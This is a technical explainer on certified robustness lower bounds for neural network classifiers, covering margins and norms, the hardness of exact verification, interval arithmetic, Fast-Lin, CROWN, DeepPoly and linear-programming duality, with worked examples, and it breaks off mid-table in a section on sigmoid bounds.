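# Robustness lower bounds for neural networks: linear relaxation, Lipschitz bounds and CLEVER scores

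## What is a robustness lower bound, and why not compute the exact distance?

For a given neural network and input, a robustness lower bound is a distance such that any smaller change to the input leaves the network's prediction the same. Interest in these bounds grew after 2013, when researchers found adversarial examples, which are inputs that a well-trained network misclassifies after a slight change, often one that no person would notice. Testing cannot show that an input has no adversarial examples nearby, because even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains too many points to try. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Reluplex* with a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not prove anything about the untested inputs between them.

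Some published lower bounds are proven, but others are statistical estimates, called "lower bounds" only because that is what they are meant to estimate.

### Margin, ball and distance

A classifier takes a vector x of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes one score, called a logit, for each of K classes. The logits are written f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative.

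Let c be the class that the network predicts at the original input x0, and let j be a rival class. The margin is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). It is positive at x0, and j scores higher than c when the margin falls below zero. Each rival has its own margin, so a classifier of the ten handwritten digits has nine.

The allowed perturbed inputs form a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x0. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a cube. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates.

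For a linear margin g(x) = w·x + b, the ℓp distance from x0 to the nearest point where the margin reaches zero, and the rival class ties, is g(x0)/‖w‖_q. Here ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula holds because a perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, and the largest such change over all δ of ℓp size at most ε is ε‖w‖_q. The norms ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For w = (3, −4) and a margin of 7 at x0, the distance is 7/7 = 1 in ℓ∞, 7/5 = 1.4 in ℓ2 and 7/4 = 1.75 in ℓ1. These distances differ for the same classifier and input, so radii in different norms are not directly comparable.

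The true distance r0, also called the minimum adversarial distortion, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) separates two versions of it. An untargeted change succeeds if any other class scores highest, while a targeted change has to make one chosen class score highest. The untargeted r0 is the smallest distance at which any of the K − 1 margins reaches zero, so certifying it requires bounding every margin and keeping the smallest radius. For example, a certificate against the digit 7 does not rule out a change to the digit 9. For a targeted change, a negative margin means the chosen class scores higher than c, but a third class may still score higher than both. A radius computed from that one margin can therefore be smaller than the true targeted distance, though it is still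 a valid lower bound.

### Where each number stands relative to r0

Two quantities have a fixed place:

certified lower bound ≤ r0 ≤ attack distance

The lower bound is a radius with a proof that covers every point of the ball. The upper bound is the size of a perturbation found by an attack, meaning a search for adversarial examples. Anyone can check this attack distance by running the network once on the altered input. A weak attack overestimates the exact distance and makes the network look safer than it is, while a weak proof technique underestimates it. For years researchers mostly reported attack distances, and Weng and colleagues objected that this confuses the robustness of the network with the skill of the attacker.

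Their own alternative, the CLEVER score, estimates from sampled gradients how steeply the margin can fall and converts that slope into a distance. They describe it as an estimator of a lower bound. Computing it neither proves anything about the points that weren't sampled nor produces an adversarial example, so the score may lie below the certified bound, between the certified bound and r0, or above r0. A reader can't tell which from the score alone.

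All four quantities are available together only for very small networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computed them for a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Over 100 test images with randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ∞ values were 0.0309 for their certified bound, 0.0428 for CLEVER, 0.0777 for the exact distance and 0.0806 for the best attack. The average certified bound was about 40% of the average exact distance, and the average for the attack was about 4% above it. CLEVER's average was also below the exact average, but this does not show that its estimate was below the exact distance for every image or would be for other networks.

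For a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, the certified ℓ∞ bound was 0.00134 and the attack distance was 0.0218, about sixteen times as large. The exact distance r0 lies somewhere between the two, but computing it was infeasible for that network.

### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a ball and a claim such as "the margin stays positive", and tries to prove or disprove the claim. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such programs, lists the possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A sound verifier returns "holds" only when the claim is true. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the claim is false.

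Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete, because they replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to compute. Linear relaxation, which encloses each activation function between straight lines, works this way. If such a method fails to certify ε = 0.1, the network may still be robust at 0.1. An adversarial example within that distance would show that it isn't.

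A sound verifier for a fixed ε can also find a certified radius if one runs it repeatedly, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure, and keeps the largest ε it certified. With a complete verifier, this search converges to r0 itself. Katz and colleagues used their complete verifier, Reluplex, on one of the aircraft networks. For one input, it proved robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.025 and found an adversarial input within 0.05, so r0 lies between those two values.

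### Example A, solved exactly

The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and a single margin:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

g(x) = 3 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The original input is x0 = (0, 0), where g = 3. The ℓ∞ perturbation ball is the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε. We can think of the predicted class's score as a constant 3 and the rival's as ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

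Each neuron is either active or inactive, which makes four cases, and in each case g is a linear function.

- With both neurons active, g = 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 3 − 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most ε, the smallest value is 3 − 2ε, and g takes it along the whole right-hand edge of the square.
- With only z₁ active, g = 3 − x₁ − x₂. Neither coordinate exceeds ε, so g is at least 3 − 2ε, with equality at the corner (ε, ε).
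- With only z₂ active, g = 3 − x₁ + x₂. The smallest value is again 3 − 2ε, at the corner (ε, −ε).
- With both neurons inactive, g = 3 everywhere.

The minimum of g over the ball is therefore 3 − 2ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1.5, so r0 = 1.5. At exactly 1.5 the two classes tie, and for any larger ε the point (ε, 0) has a negative margin. An attack that finds (1.6, 0), where g = −0.2, has found a valid adversarial example at distance 1.6. A proof that g stays positive up to 1.2 would certify a lower bound of 1.2. An estimator could return 1.2 or 1.8, and without the exact solution nobody could tell that only 1.2 is a valid lower bound.

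The answer here is also 1.5 in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, because the perturbation (1.5, 0) has size 1.5 in all three norms and no perturbation is smaller in ℓ1 or ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

### Why the same calculation fails on larger networks

Two neurons gave four cases, and n ReLU neurons give up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear problem. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLU neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns never occur for any input, so the real count can be far lower. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the number of linear regions as O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. For Example A, with n = 2, ℓ = 2 and d = 2, the expression inside the O equals 4. But the exponent grows with d, so the expression becomes very large for MNIST images,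 which have 784 pixels.

A better algorithm might avoid going through the cases, but probably not efficiently on every network. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

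Their proof turns a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Katz and colleagues use one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute for each clause

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three terms. This y equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the y values. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a program that could always decide whether it does would solve 3-SAT.

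The original proof had gaps. The extra neurons meant to force each real-valued input close to 0 or 1 also produce a permitted output at 0.5. The proof also didn't limit how many digits a solution might need, which matters for membership in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show membership in NP, they guess which linear piece of its activation function each neuron is on, which leaves only a linear program to solve. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

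The NP-completeness result concerns the search for a violation. Certification requires showing that the ball contains none, so *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes verification as coNP-hard for two-layer networks (coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are easy to check). A single adversarial example is a short, easily checked proof that a network is not robust at ε, but robustness does not always have a short proof unless NP = coNP, which few people expect.

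### Approximating the distance is hard too

Approximating r0 within a known factor can also be intractable. An approximation algorithm would return a radius r that is certainly below r0, with a known limit on the approximation ratio r0/r. In their second paper, on fast certified bounds, Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ1 distance of a ReLU network with n neurons within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The problem remains intractable even though this ratio allows more error for larger networks.

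The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain all n of its elements. In the simplified version of the construction, each set becomes a network input that is 0 or 1, and each element becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the input for at least one set containing that element is 1. The network's output is positive only when all n hidden neurons output 1. The original input is all zeros, and changing an input from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to the ℓ1 distance, so the smallest perturbation that makes the output positive has an ℓ1 norm equal to the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP, so the same limit applies to approximating the smallest perturbation.

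The full proof handles real-valued inputs using neurons that take maxima and minima. Building these from ReLUs takes extra neurons, so the exact constant in front of ln n probably matters less than the conclusion that no constant ratio is achievable. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), the same construction also rules out algorithms running in 2^(o(nᶜ)) steps, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

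### What the worst case does not imply

These theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network. They do not imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify, or that a certified bound for it has to be loose. The proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles and covering problems, rather than networks trained on images. The approximation theorem also applies only to ℓ1, while most published certificates use ℓ∞ or ℓ2. It describes growth as n increases, so although ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons, bounds on a network of that size need not be off by a factor of nine.

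Verifying the aircraft networks was easier in practice than 2³⁰⁰ cases would suggest. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest needed no further splits. The time needed also depended heavily on the size of the ball. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, which helps explain this. In a small ball, most neurons are either always active or always inactive, so they behave as linear functions. Only the unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign within the ball, create separate cases, and k of them create at most 2ᵏ.

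The hard cases, however, do not depend on exact weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) summarises a result from Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, which adds independent random noise to every parameter of a network. Even then, no complete algorithm is efficient in the corresponding average sense unless NP ⊆ BPP (roughly, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently). The result covers constructed networks with added noise, not trained ones, so how hard typical trained networks are to verify remains a question for experiments.

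For many purposes, practical methods give up completeness and any guaranteed approximation ratio but still return a proven lower bound. Fast-Lin, the linear relaxation method of Weng and colleagues, runs in polynomial time and returns a radius that is never above r0, but it doesn't guarantee how close the two are. On their small MNIST networks, the exact distance was two to three times the certified radius, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

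## How do two straight lines per ReLU give a certified bound?

Linear relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. This gives a linear function that lies below the margin, and its minimum over a ball has a simple formula. A comparison with interval arithmetic, a cruder method, shows why the lines are useful.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε, every input coordinate starts with a range of width 2ε, and the program carries these ranges forward through the network. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each range whose weight is positive and the upper end of each range whose weight is negative. To find the largest value, it uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases, so it turns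 the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In Example A, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range from −2ε to 2ε, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2ε. The margin is 3 minus the two outputs, which gives

g ≥ 3 − 2ε − 2ε = 3 − 4ε.

This is positive for ε below 0.75, so intervals certify a radius of 0.75, half of the true distance of 1.5.

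The bound is loose because no input in the square makes both neurons output 2ε. For z₁ to reach 2ε, x₂ has to be ε, and then z₂ is 0. For z₂ to reach 2ε, x₂ has to be −ε, and then z₁ is 0. An interval records how large a neuron's output can get, but not which inputs make it that large, so the calculation adds two maxima that never occur together. Similarly, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. In a deep network these errors can build up, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

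### Two lines around a ReLU

The loss would be smaller if the program kept each neuron as a function of the input instead of reducing it to a range. Linear functions of the same inputs add exactly, so the x₂ in z₁ would cancel the −x₂ in z₂. The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, gets around this by using the pre-activation bounds l and u, the limits on a neuron's input z over the whole ball. There are three cases:

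- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the ball, and its output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive everywhere in the ball, and its output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its output lies between two lines:

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), the endpoints of the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. Since the ReLU is convex, its graph stays on or below this line over that range. The lower line goes through the origin with slope d = u/(u − l), which is between 0 and 1. When z is positive, dz is at most z, and when z is negative, dz is below 0, so this line never rises above the ReLU.

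The upper line is only valid between l and u. Outside that range it drops below the ReLU, so a proof that uses too narrow a range is invalid. Too wide a range is safe but makes the bound looser. The two lines are parallel, with a vertical distance of −ul/(u − l) between them, and within the range neither is further than that from the ReLU. For a range from −2 to 2 the distance is 1. It shrinks to zero as either end of the range approaches zero, so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds very little error.

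### Substituting back to the input

Take a network with one hidden layer and the margin

g(x) = b + w₁ReLU(z₁) + … + wₙReLU(zₙ).

A lower bound on g needs a lower bound on every term. If a weight is positive, its term is smallest when the ReLU is small, so Fast-Lin replaces that ReLU with its lower line. If the weight is negative, the term is smallest when the ReLU is large, and Fast-Lin uses the upper line. Each z is itself a linear function of the input, so writing it out in terms of x leaves a single linear function:

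g(x) ≥ a·x + k for every x in the ball,

where the vector a and the constant k collect all the terms. As for any linear function, the dual norm gives the smallest value over the ball:

a·x0 + k − ε‖a‖_q.

If this number is positive, the margin is positive on the whole ball. The formula works for any ℓp norm and doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

In Example A, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both output weights are −1, so both ReLUs get their upper line:

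g ≥ 3 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε) = 3 − 2ε − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 3 − 2ε − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at most ε, the margin is at least 3 − 3ε, which is positive for ε below 1. Linear relaxation therefore certifies a radius of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for intervals and a true distance of 1.5. The certified radius is smaller than the true distance because the upper lines overestimate the ReLU outputs. At the input (ε, 0), each ReLU outputs ε but its upper line gives 1.5ε, so the two neurons together put the bound ε below the true margin.

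The same calculation works in other norms once the ranges of z₁ and z₂ are adjusted. Each neuron has two weights of magnitude 1, so the dual norm gives a range of ±√2ε for an ℓ2 ball and ±ε for an ℓ1 ball.

| Perturbation ball | Range of z₁ and z₂ | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear relaxation | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ±2ε | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | ±1.41ε | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
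| ℓ1 | ±ε | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In ℓ1 both methods are exact. Both z₁ and z₂ reach their maximum of ε at the point (ε, 0), which is in the ball, so adding the two maxima does not loosen the bound here.

### More than one hidden layer

The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so a program has to find these first. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's input is w·x + b, and its exact limits over the ball are w·x0 + b ± ε‖w‖_q. For the second layer, Fast-Lin treats each neuron's input as the output of a smaller network and bounds it by the substitution just described. For the upper limit, it swaps the lines, using the upper line for positive coefficients and the lower line for negative ones. These limits determine the second layer's lines, which the program uses to bound the inputs to the third layer, and so on up to the margin.

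Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, present a closely related method called DeepPoly and explain it on a small network. Its first hidden layer happens to be that of Example A. If h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), the rest of the network is

s = h₁ + h₂

t = h₁ − h₂

y₁ = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) + 1

y₂ = ReLU(t),

where y₁ and y₂ are the logits of two classes. The ball is the square with ε = 1, so z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2 and both upper lines are z/2 + 1. Interval arithmetic gives s ≤ 4. Substitution gives s ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, and therefore s ≤ 3. The true maximum is 2.

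When there are several layers, the sign that decides between the two lines is the sign of a neuron's combined coefficient, after everything above it has been written out. An upper bound on y₁ shows the difference. The input s is never negative, so ReLU(s) = s, and t lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(t) ≤ t/2 + 1. Together these give

y₁ ≤ s + t/2 + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2.

The weight of h₂ in t is −1, but its combined coefficient is +0.5, so h₂ gets its upper line. Writing everything in terms of x then gives y₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, which is at most 5.5. The true maximum is 5. Bounding s and t separately and adding the results, with the upper line for h₂ in s and a lower bound of 0 for h₂ in t, would give 6. Working backwards from the output lets terms cancel before the program chooses a line, which is why these methods use backward substitution instead of carrying bounds forward.

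### Bounding the margin instead of two logits

The same principle applies to the last step. Suppose we want to show that y₁ is larger than y₂ on the whole square. Separate bounds on the logits are y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 2, which only show that y₁ − y₂ ≥ −1. That proves nothing about the prediction. But ReLU(t) occurs in both logits, and in the difference it disappears:

y₁ − y₂ = ReLU(s) + 1.

This is at least 1, so the network is robust on the square. Singh and colleagues use the example to make exactly this point.

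Bounding the margin directly takes only a small change to the program. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the margin is too, with weights equal to the predicted class's weights minus the rival's. Weng and colleagues replace the last weight matrix with this single row of differences before computing the bound.

### The complete algorithm

In Example A the bound was a simple formula in ε, so we could solve for the radius directly. Usually this is impossible, because l and u change with ε at every neuron, and the slopes of the lines change with them. Fast-Lin therefore computes the bound for one value of ε at a time and searches for the largest ε it can certify.

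The pseudocode below numbers the layers 1 to m, and layer m computes the margin. W[k] and b[k] are the weights and biases of layer k, and row-wise operations apply to every neuron of a layer at once.

```
function MARGIN_BOUND(ε)
    for k = 1 to m
        A ← W[k];  low ← b[k];  high ← b[k]

        for i = k − 1 down to 1            (go back towards the input)
            for each unstable neuron r of layer i, and each row j of A
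                if A[j,r] < 0:  low[j]  ← low[j]  − A[j,r]·d[i,r]·l[i,r]
                if A[j,r] > 0:  high[j] ← high[j] − A[j,r]·d[i,r]·l[i,r]
            multiply each column r of A by d[i,r]
            low ← low + A·b[i];  high ← high + A·b[i]
            A ← A·W[i]

        l[k] ← A·x0 + low  − ε·(ℓq norm of each row of A)
        u[k] ← A·x0 + high + ε·(ℓq norm of each row of A)

        for each neuron r of layer k
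            d[k,r] ← 1              if l[k,r] ≥ 0
                     0              if u[k,r] ≤ 0
                     u/(u − l)      otherwise
    return l[m]

function CERTIFIED_RADIUS(start)
    good ← 0;  bad ← start
    while MARGIN_BOUND(bad) > 0 and the step limit is not reached
        good ← bad;  bad ← 2·bad
    repeat until bad − good is small enough
        mid ← (good + bad)/2
        if MARGIN_BOUND(mid) > 0:  good ← mid   else:  bad ← mid
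    return good
```

For Example A, the first pass through the outer loop gives l = −2ε and u = 2ε. In the second pass, A starts as (−1, −1) and low starts as 3. Each neuron subtracts ε from low, and multiplying by the slopes and by W[1] turns A into (−1, 0). The last step returns 3 − 2ε − ε = 3 − 3ε, the same value as before.

The radius the search returns is valid because the program has proved the margin positive at that radius. It may not be the largest radius the method could certify. The lines change with ε, so the bound does not have to fall steadily as the ball grows, and the method could fail at one radius but succeed at a larger one.

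Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. If every layer has n neurons, bounding layer k takes about k products of n-by-n matrices. Each product takes about n³ operations, so bounding all m layers takes order m²n³. Singh and colleagues count order n²m operations for each neuron, which gives the same total over all mn neurons. The binary search repeats all of this for each value of ε it tries. At a fixed ε, the algorithm can reuse the hidden-layer bounds for every rival class, so only the last pass through the outer loop differs between classes.

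A program can also save time by stopping the substitution early. DeepPoly stores the numerical range of every neuron, so it can go back a few layers and then insert the ranges stored there. The resulting bound is still valid but usually looser. Stopping at the previous layer for every neuron gives interval arithmetic.

### CROWN and the choice of the lower line

Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, so a single matrix A serves for the lower and upper limits, which differ only in their constants. But any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, and some of these lie much closer to it than Fast-Lin's lower line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which chooses one of these lines separately for each unstable neuron. CROWN also covers networks with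 curved activation functions.

Consider the neuron with input s in the network of Singh and colleagues. With Fast-Lin's lower lines, which have slope 1/2 in the first layer, s is at least z₁/2 + z₂/2 = x₁, and therefore at least −1. Fast-Lin thus works with l = −1 and u = 3, which makes the slope of its lines for this neuron 3/4. The area between the ReLU and a lower line of slope α has two parts:

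- To the left of zero, the ReLU is 0 and the line is αz, which leaves an area of αl²/2.
- To the right of zero, the ReLU is z and the line is αz, which leaves an area of (1 − α)u²/2.

For l = −1 and u = 3, the total is 0.5α + 4.5(1 − α).

| Slope of the lower line | Area left of zero | Area right of zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (Fast-Lin) | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

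The total is a linear function of α, so its minimum is at one of the two ends, and CROWN uses only the slopes 0 and 1. It takes slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. For example, a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3 gets slope 1. DeepPoly follows the same rule, except that it takes slope 0 when u = |l|. The upper line is the same as in Fast-Lin.

The choice makes no difference in Example A. Both output weights are negative, so only the upper lines enter the calculation, and CROWN also certifies 1.0.

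On larger networks, CROWN certifies larger radii than Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the same 100 test images and averaged the certified radii. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's average was 19 to 21% higher than Fast-Lin's, depending on the norm. On the seven-layer CIFAR network, CROWN's average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00169, 26% higher than Fast-Lin's 0.00134. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long in these tests, mainly because unequal slopes require separate matrices for the lower and upper limits. The average attack distance on the CIFAR network was still about thirteen times CROWN's certified radius.

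A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound, however, because the area measures the fit over a neuron's whole range, while the certificate depends on the one input where the linear function is smallest. The network of Singh and colleagues makes this easy to see. In its first layer l = −2 and u = 2, so every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area of 2. Yet the slope has a large effect on the bound for y₁ − y₂ over the square with ε = 1:

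- Fast-Lin uses slope 1/2 in the first layer and 3/4 for s. The bound is 0.75x₁ + 1, which is at least 0.25, so the network is certified.
- CROWN's rule gives slope 1 in the first layer. Then s can appear as low as −2, its own lower line also has slope 1, and the bound is 2x₁ + 1. This can be −1, so there is no certificate.
- DeepPoly takes slope 0 in the first layer. Then s is at least 0, and the bound is 1, which is the true minimum.

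Interval arithmetic, the crudest of these methods, also gives s ≥ 0, which is a tighter lower limit than Fast-Lin or CROWN gives here. All of these limits are valid, so a program that computes more than one can keep the tightest. The best slope depends on the rest of the network and on the claim to be proved, so later methods optimise the slopes instead of fixing them by a rule.

### The same bound from linear programming

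Slopes 0 and 1 give the two simplest lower bounds on a ReLU's output h, which are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower bounds because, as Singh and colleagues explain, keeping both would produce far too many bounds to store after a few layers. A sum that contains p such neurons with positive coefficients would have 2^p lower bounds, since each neuron could contribute either of its two.

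A linear programme can keep both without listing the combinations. This is an optimisation problem with a linear quantity to minimise and a set of linear constraints, for which efficient general-purpose solvers exist. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, set one up for the margin. Its variables are the inputs and outputs of all neurons. Its constraints are the perturbation ball, the weighted sums in each layer, and for each unstable neuron the three sides of the triangle:

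h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Every real computation of the network satisfies these constraints, but so do many combinations of values that the network cannot produce. The minimum margin over this larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum margin.

Solving such a programme, with one variable per neuron, for every image and every rival is too slow for large networks. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using duality. Every linear programme that minimises one quantity has a dual, a companion problem that maximises another. The value of any permitted dual solution is no higher than the original minimum, so a verifier can use it as a certified bound without running a solver.

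The dual has almost the same form as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients when a network is trained. It starts with the margin and goes back layer by layer, multiplying by the weights. The pass leaves an active neuron's coefficient unchanged and sets an inactive neuron's coefficient to zero. If an unstable neuron's coefficient in the margin is negative, the pass multiplies it by u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. If it is positive, the pass multiplies it by α, which can be any number from 0 to 1 and acts as the slope of the lower line.

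Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which is Fast-Lin's slope. Weng and colleagues point out that the two methods then compute the same bounds for every layer, even though one starts from lines and the other from a dual programme. Weng's group chose equal slopes for speed, while Wong and Kolter justify the choice by the geometry of the triangle. In Example A, the dual value is the sum of 3 from the output bias, −ε from the dual norm at the input, and −ε from each of the two unstable neurons, which is again 3 − 3ε.

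Weng and colleagues used the bound to measure the robustness of networks that were already trained. Wong and Kolter trained networks to make the bound large, and produced an MNIST classifier with a proven error below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.1.

The loss from not solving the programme exactly depends on the network and the norm. In Example A nothing is lost, because the values x = (ε, 0) and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5ε satisfy all the triangle constraints and give a margin of 3 − 3ε, so no solver could find a higher minimum. When Weng and colleagues solved the programmes exactly on their MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, but the ℓ2 radius rose from 0.63 to 0.92. On larger networks they could only run a version of the linear programming method that needs less computation, and it certified ℓ∞ radii about 9 to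 10% larger than Fast-Lin's. Across their experiments, their fast methods were between 33 and 14,000 times faster than those based on linear programming, which were infeasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

Even without a solver, the calculation can be slow for large networks, because each hidden neuron needs its own l and u, and so in effect its own pass back to the input. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which builds on the method of Wong and Kolter, reports that the amount of computation grows quadratically with the size of the network in the worst case. At that rate, a network ten times as large can take a hundred times as long to certify.

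## How are sigmoid, tanh and other activations bounded?

For a curved activation function σ, CROWN's backward substitution only needs one line that stays below σ and one that stays above it for every input z between l and u:

α_L(z + β_L) ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U(z + β_U) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

The program uses these lines as it does those of a ReLU, so a new activation function needs only a rule for choosing two valid lines. Zhang and colleagues give such rules for sigmoid, tanh and arctan. These functions are curved, so nearly every neuron adds some error, whereas a ReLU is exactly linear and adds none when its input cannot change sign.

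### Chords and tangents

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Tanh and arctan have the same shape but different limits. All three are convex for negative z, where the slope increases, and concave for positive z, where it decreases. Between its two endpoints, a chord lies above a convex curve and below a concave one. A tangent does the opposite. This gives three cases:

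- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave over the whole range. The lower line is the chord between the two ends, and the upper line is a tangent at any point of the range.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The upper line is the chord, and the lower line is a tangent at any point of the range.
- If l < 0 < u, the curve changes from convex to concave inside the range, so the chord may cross it. CROWN instead looks for a line that starts at one end of the curve and touches it on the other side of zero.

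In the first two cases, a tangent at the midpoint gives the smallest area between the lines. This is because the area under a line is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, and a valid upper line can't be lower than the curve there. As with ReLU, the smallest area does not guarantee the best certificate.

For the third case, let the upper line start at the left end, (l, σ(l)), and touch the curve at d ≥ 0. Its slope is (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l), because it passes through both points. Since it is a tangent at d, its slope is also σ′(d). Therefore

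σ(d) − σ(l) = σ′(d)(d − l).

This equation has no simple formula for d, but a binary search finds it quickly. Let F(d) be the left side minus the right side. At d = 0, F is negative because the curve is convex from l to 0, which makes its tangent at 0 steeper than the chord between those points. For positive d, the derivative of F is −σ″(d)(d − l), which is positive because σ″ is negative there. F therefore crosses zero exactly once, and the search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the crossing. If F is negative at u, the line would touch the curve beyond the range, and the chord from l to u is a valid and tighter upper line.

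The lower line is constructed in the same way from the right end. It touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 where

σ(u) − σ(d) = σ′(d)(u − d),

and if that point lies to the left of l, the chord replaces it.

### The sigmoid between −2 and 3

At the ends of this range, σ(−2) = 0.119 and σ(3) = 0.953. The search for the upper line starts with d between 0 and 3. At 1.5, F is 0.176, so the solution is smaller. At 0.75, F is −0.039, so it is larger. Further steps lead to d ≈ 0.917, where the slope is about 0.204. For the lower line, the search gives d ≈ −1.264 and a slope of about 0.172. The two lines are

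upper: 0.119 + 0.204(z + 2)

lower: 0.953 − 0.172(3 − z).

| z | Lower line | Sigmoid | Upper line |
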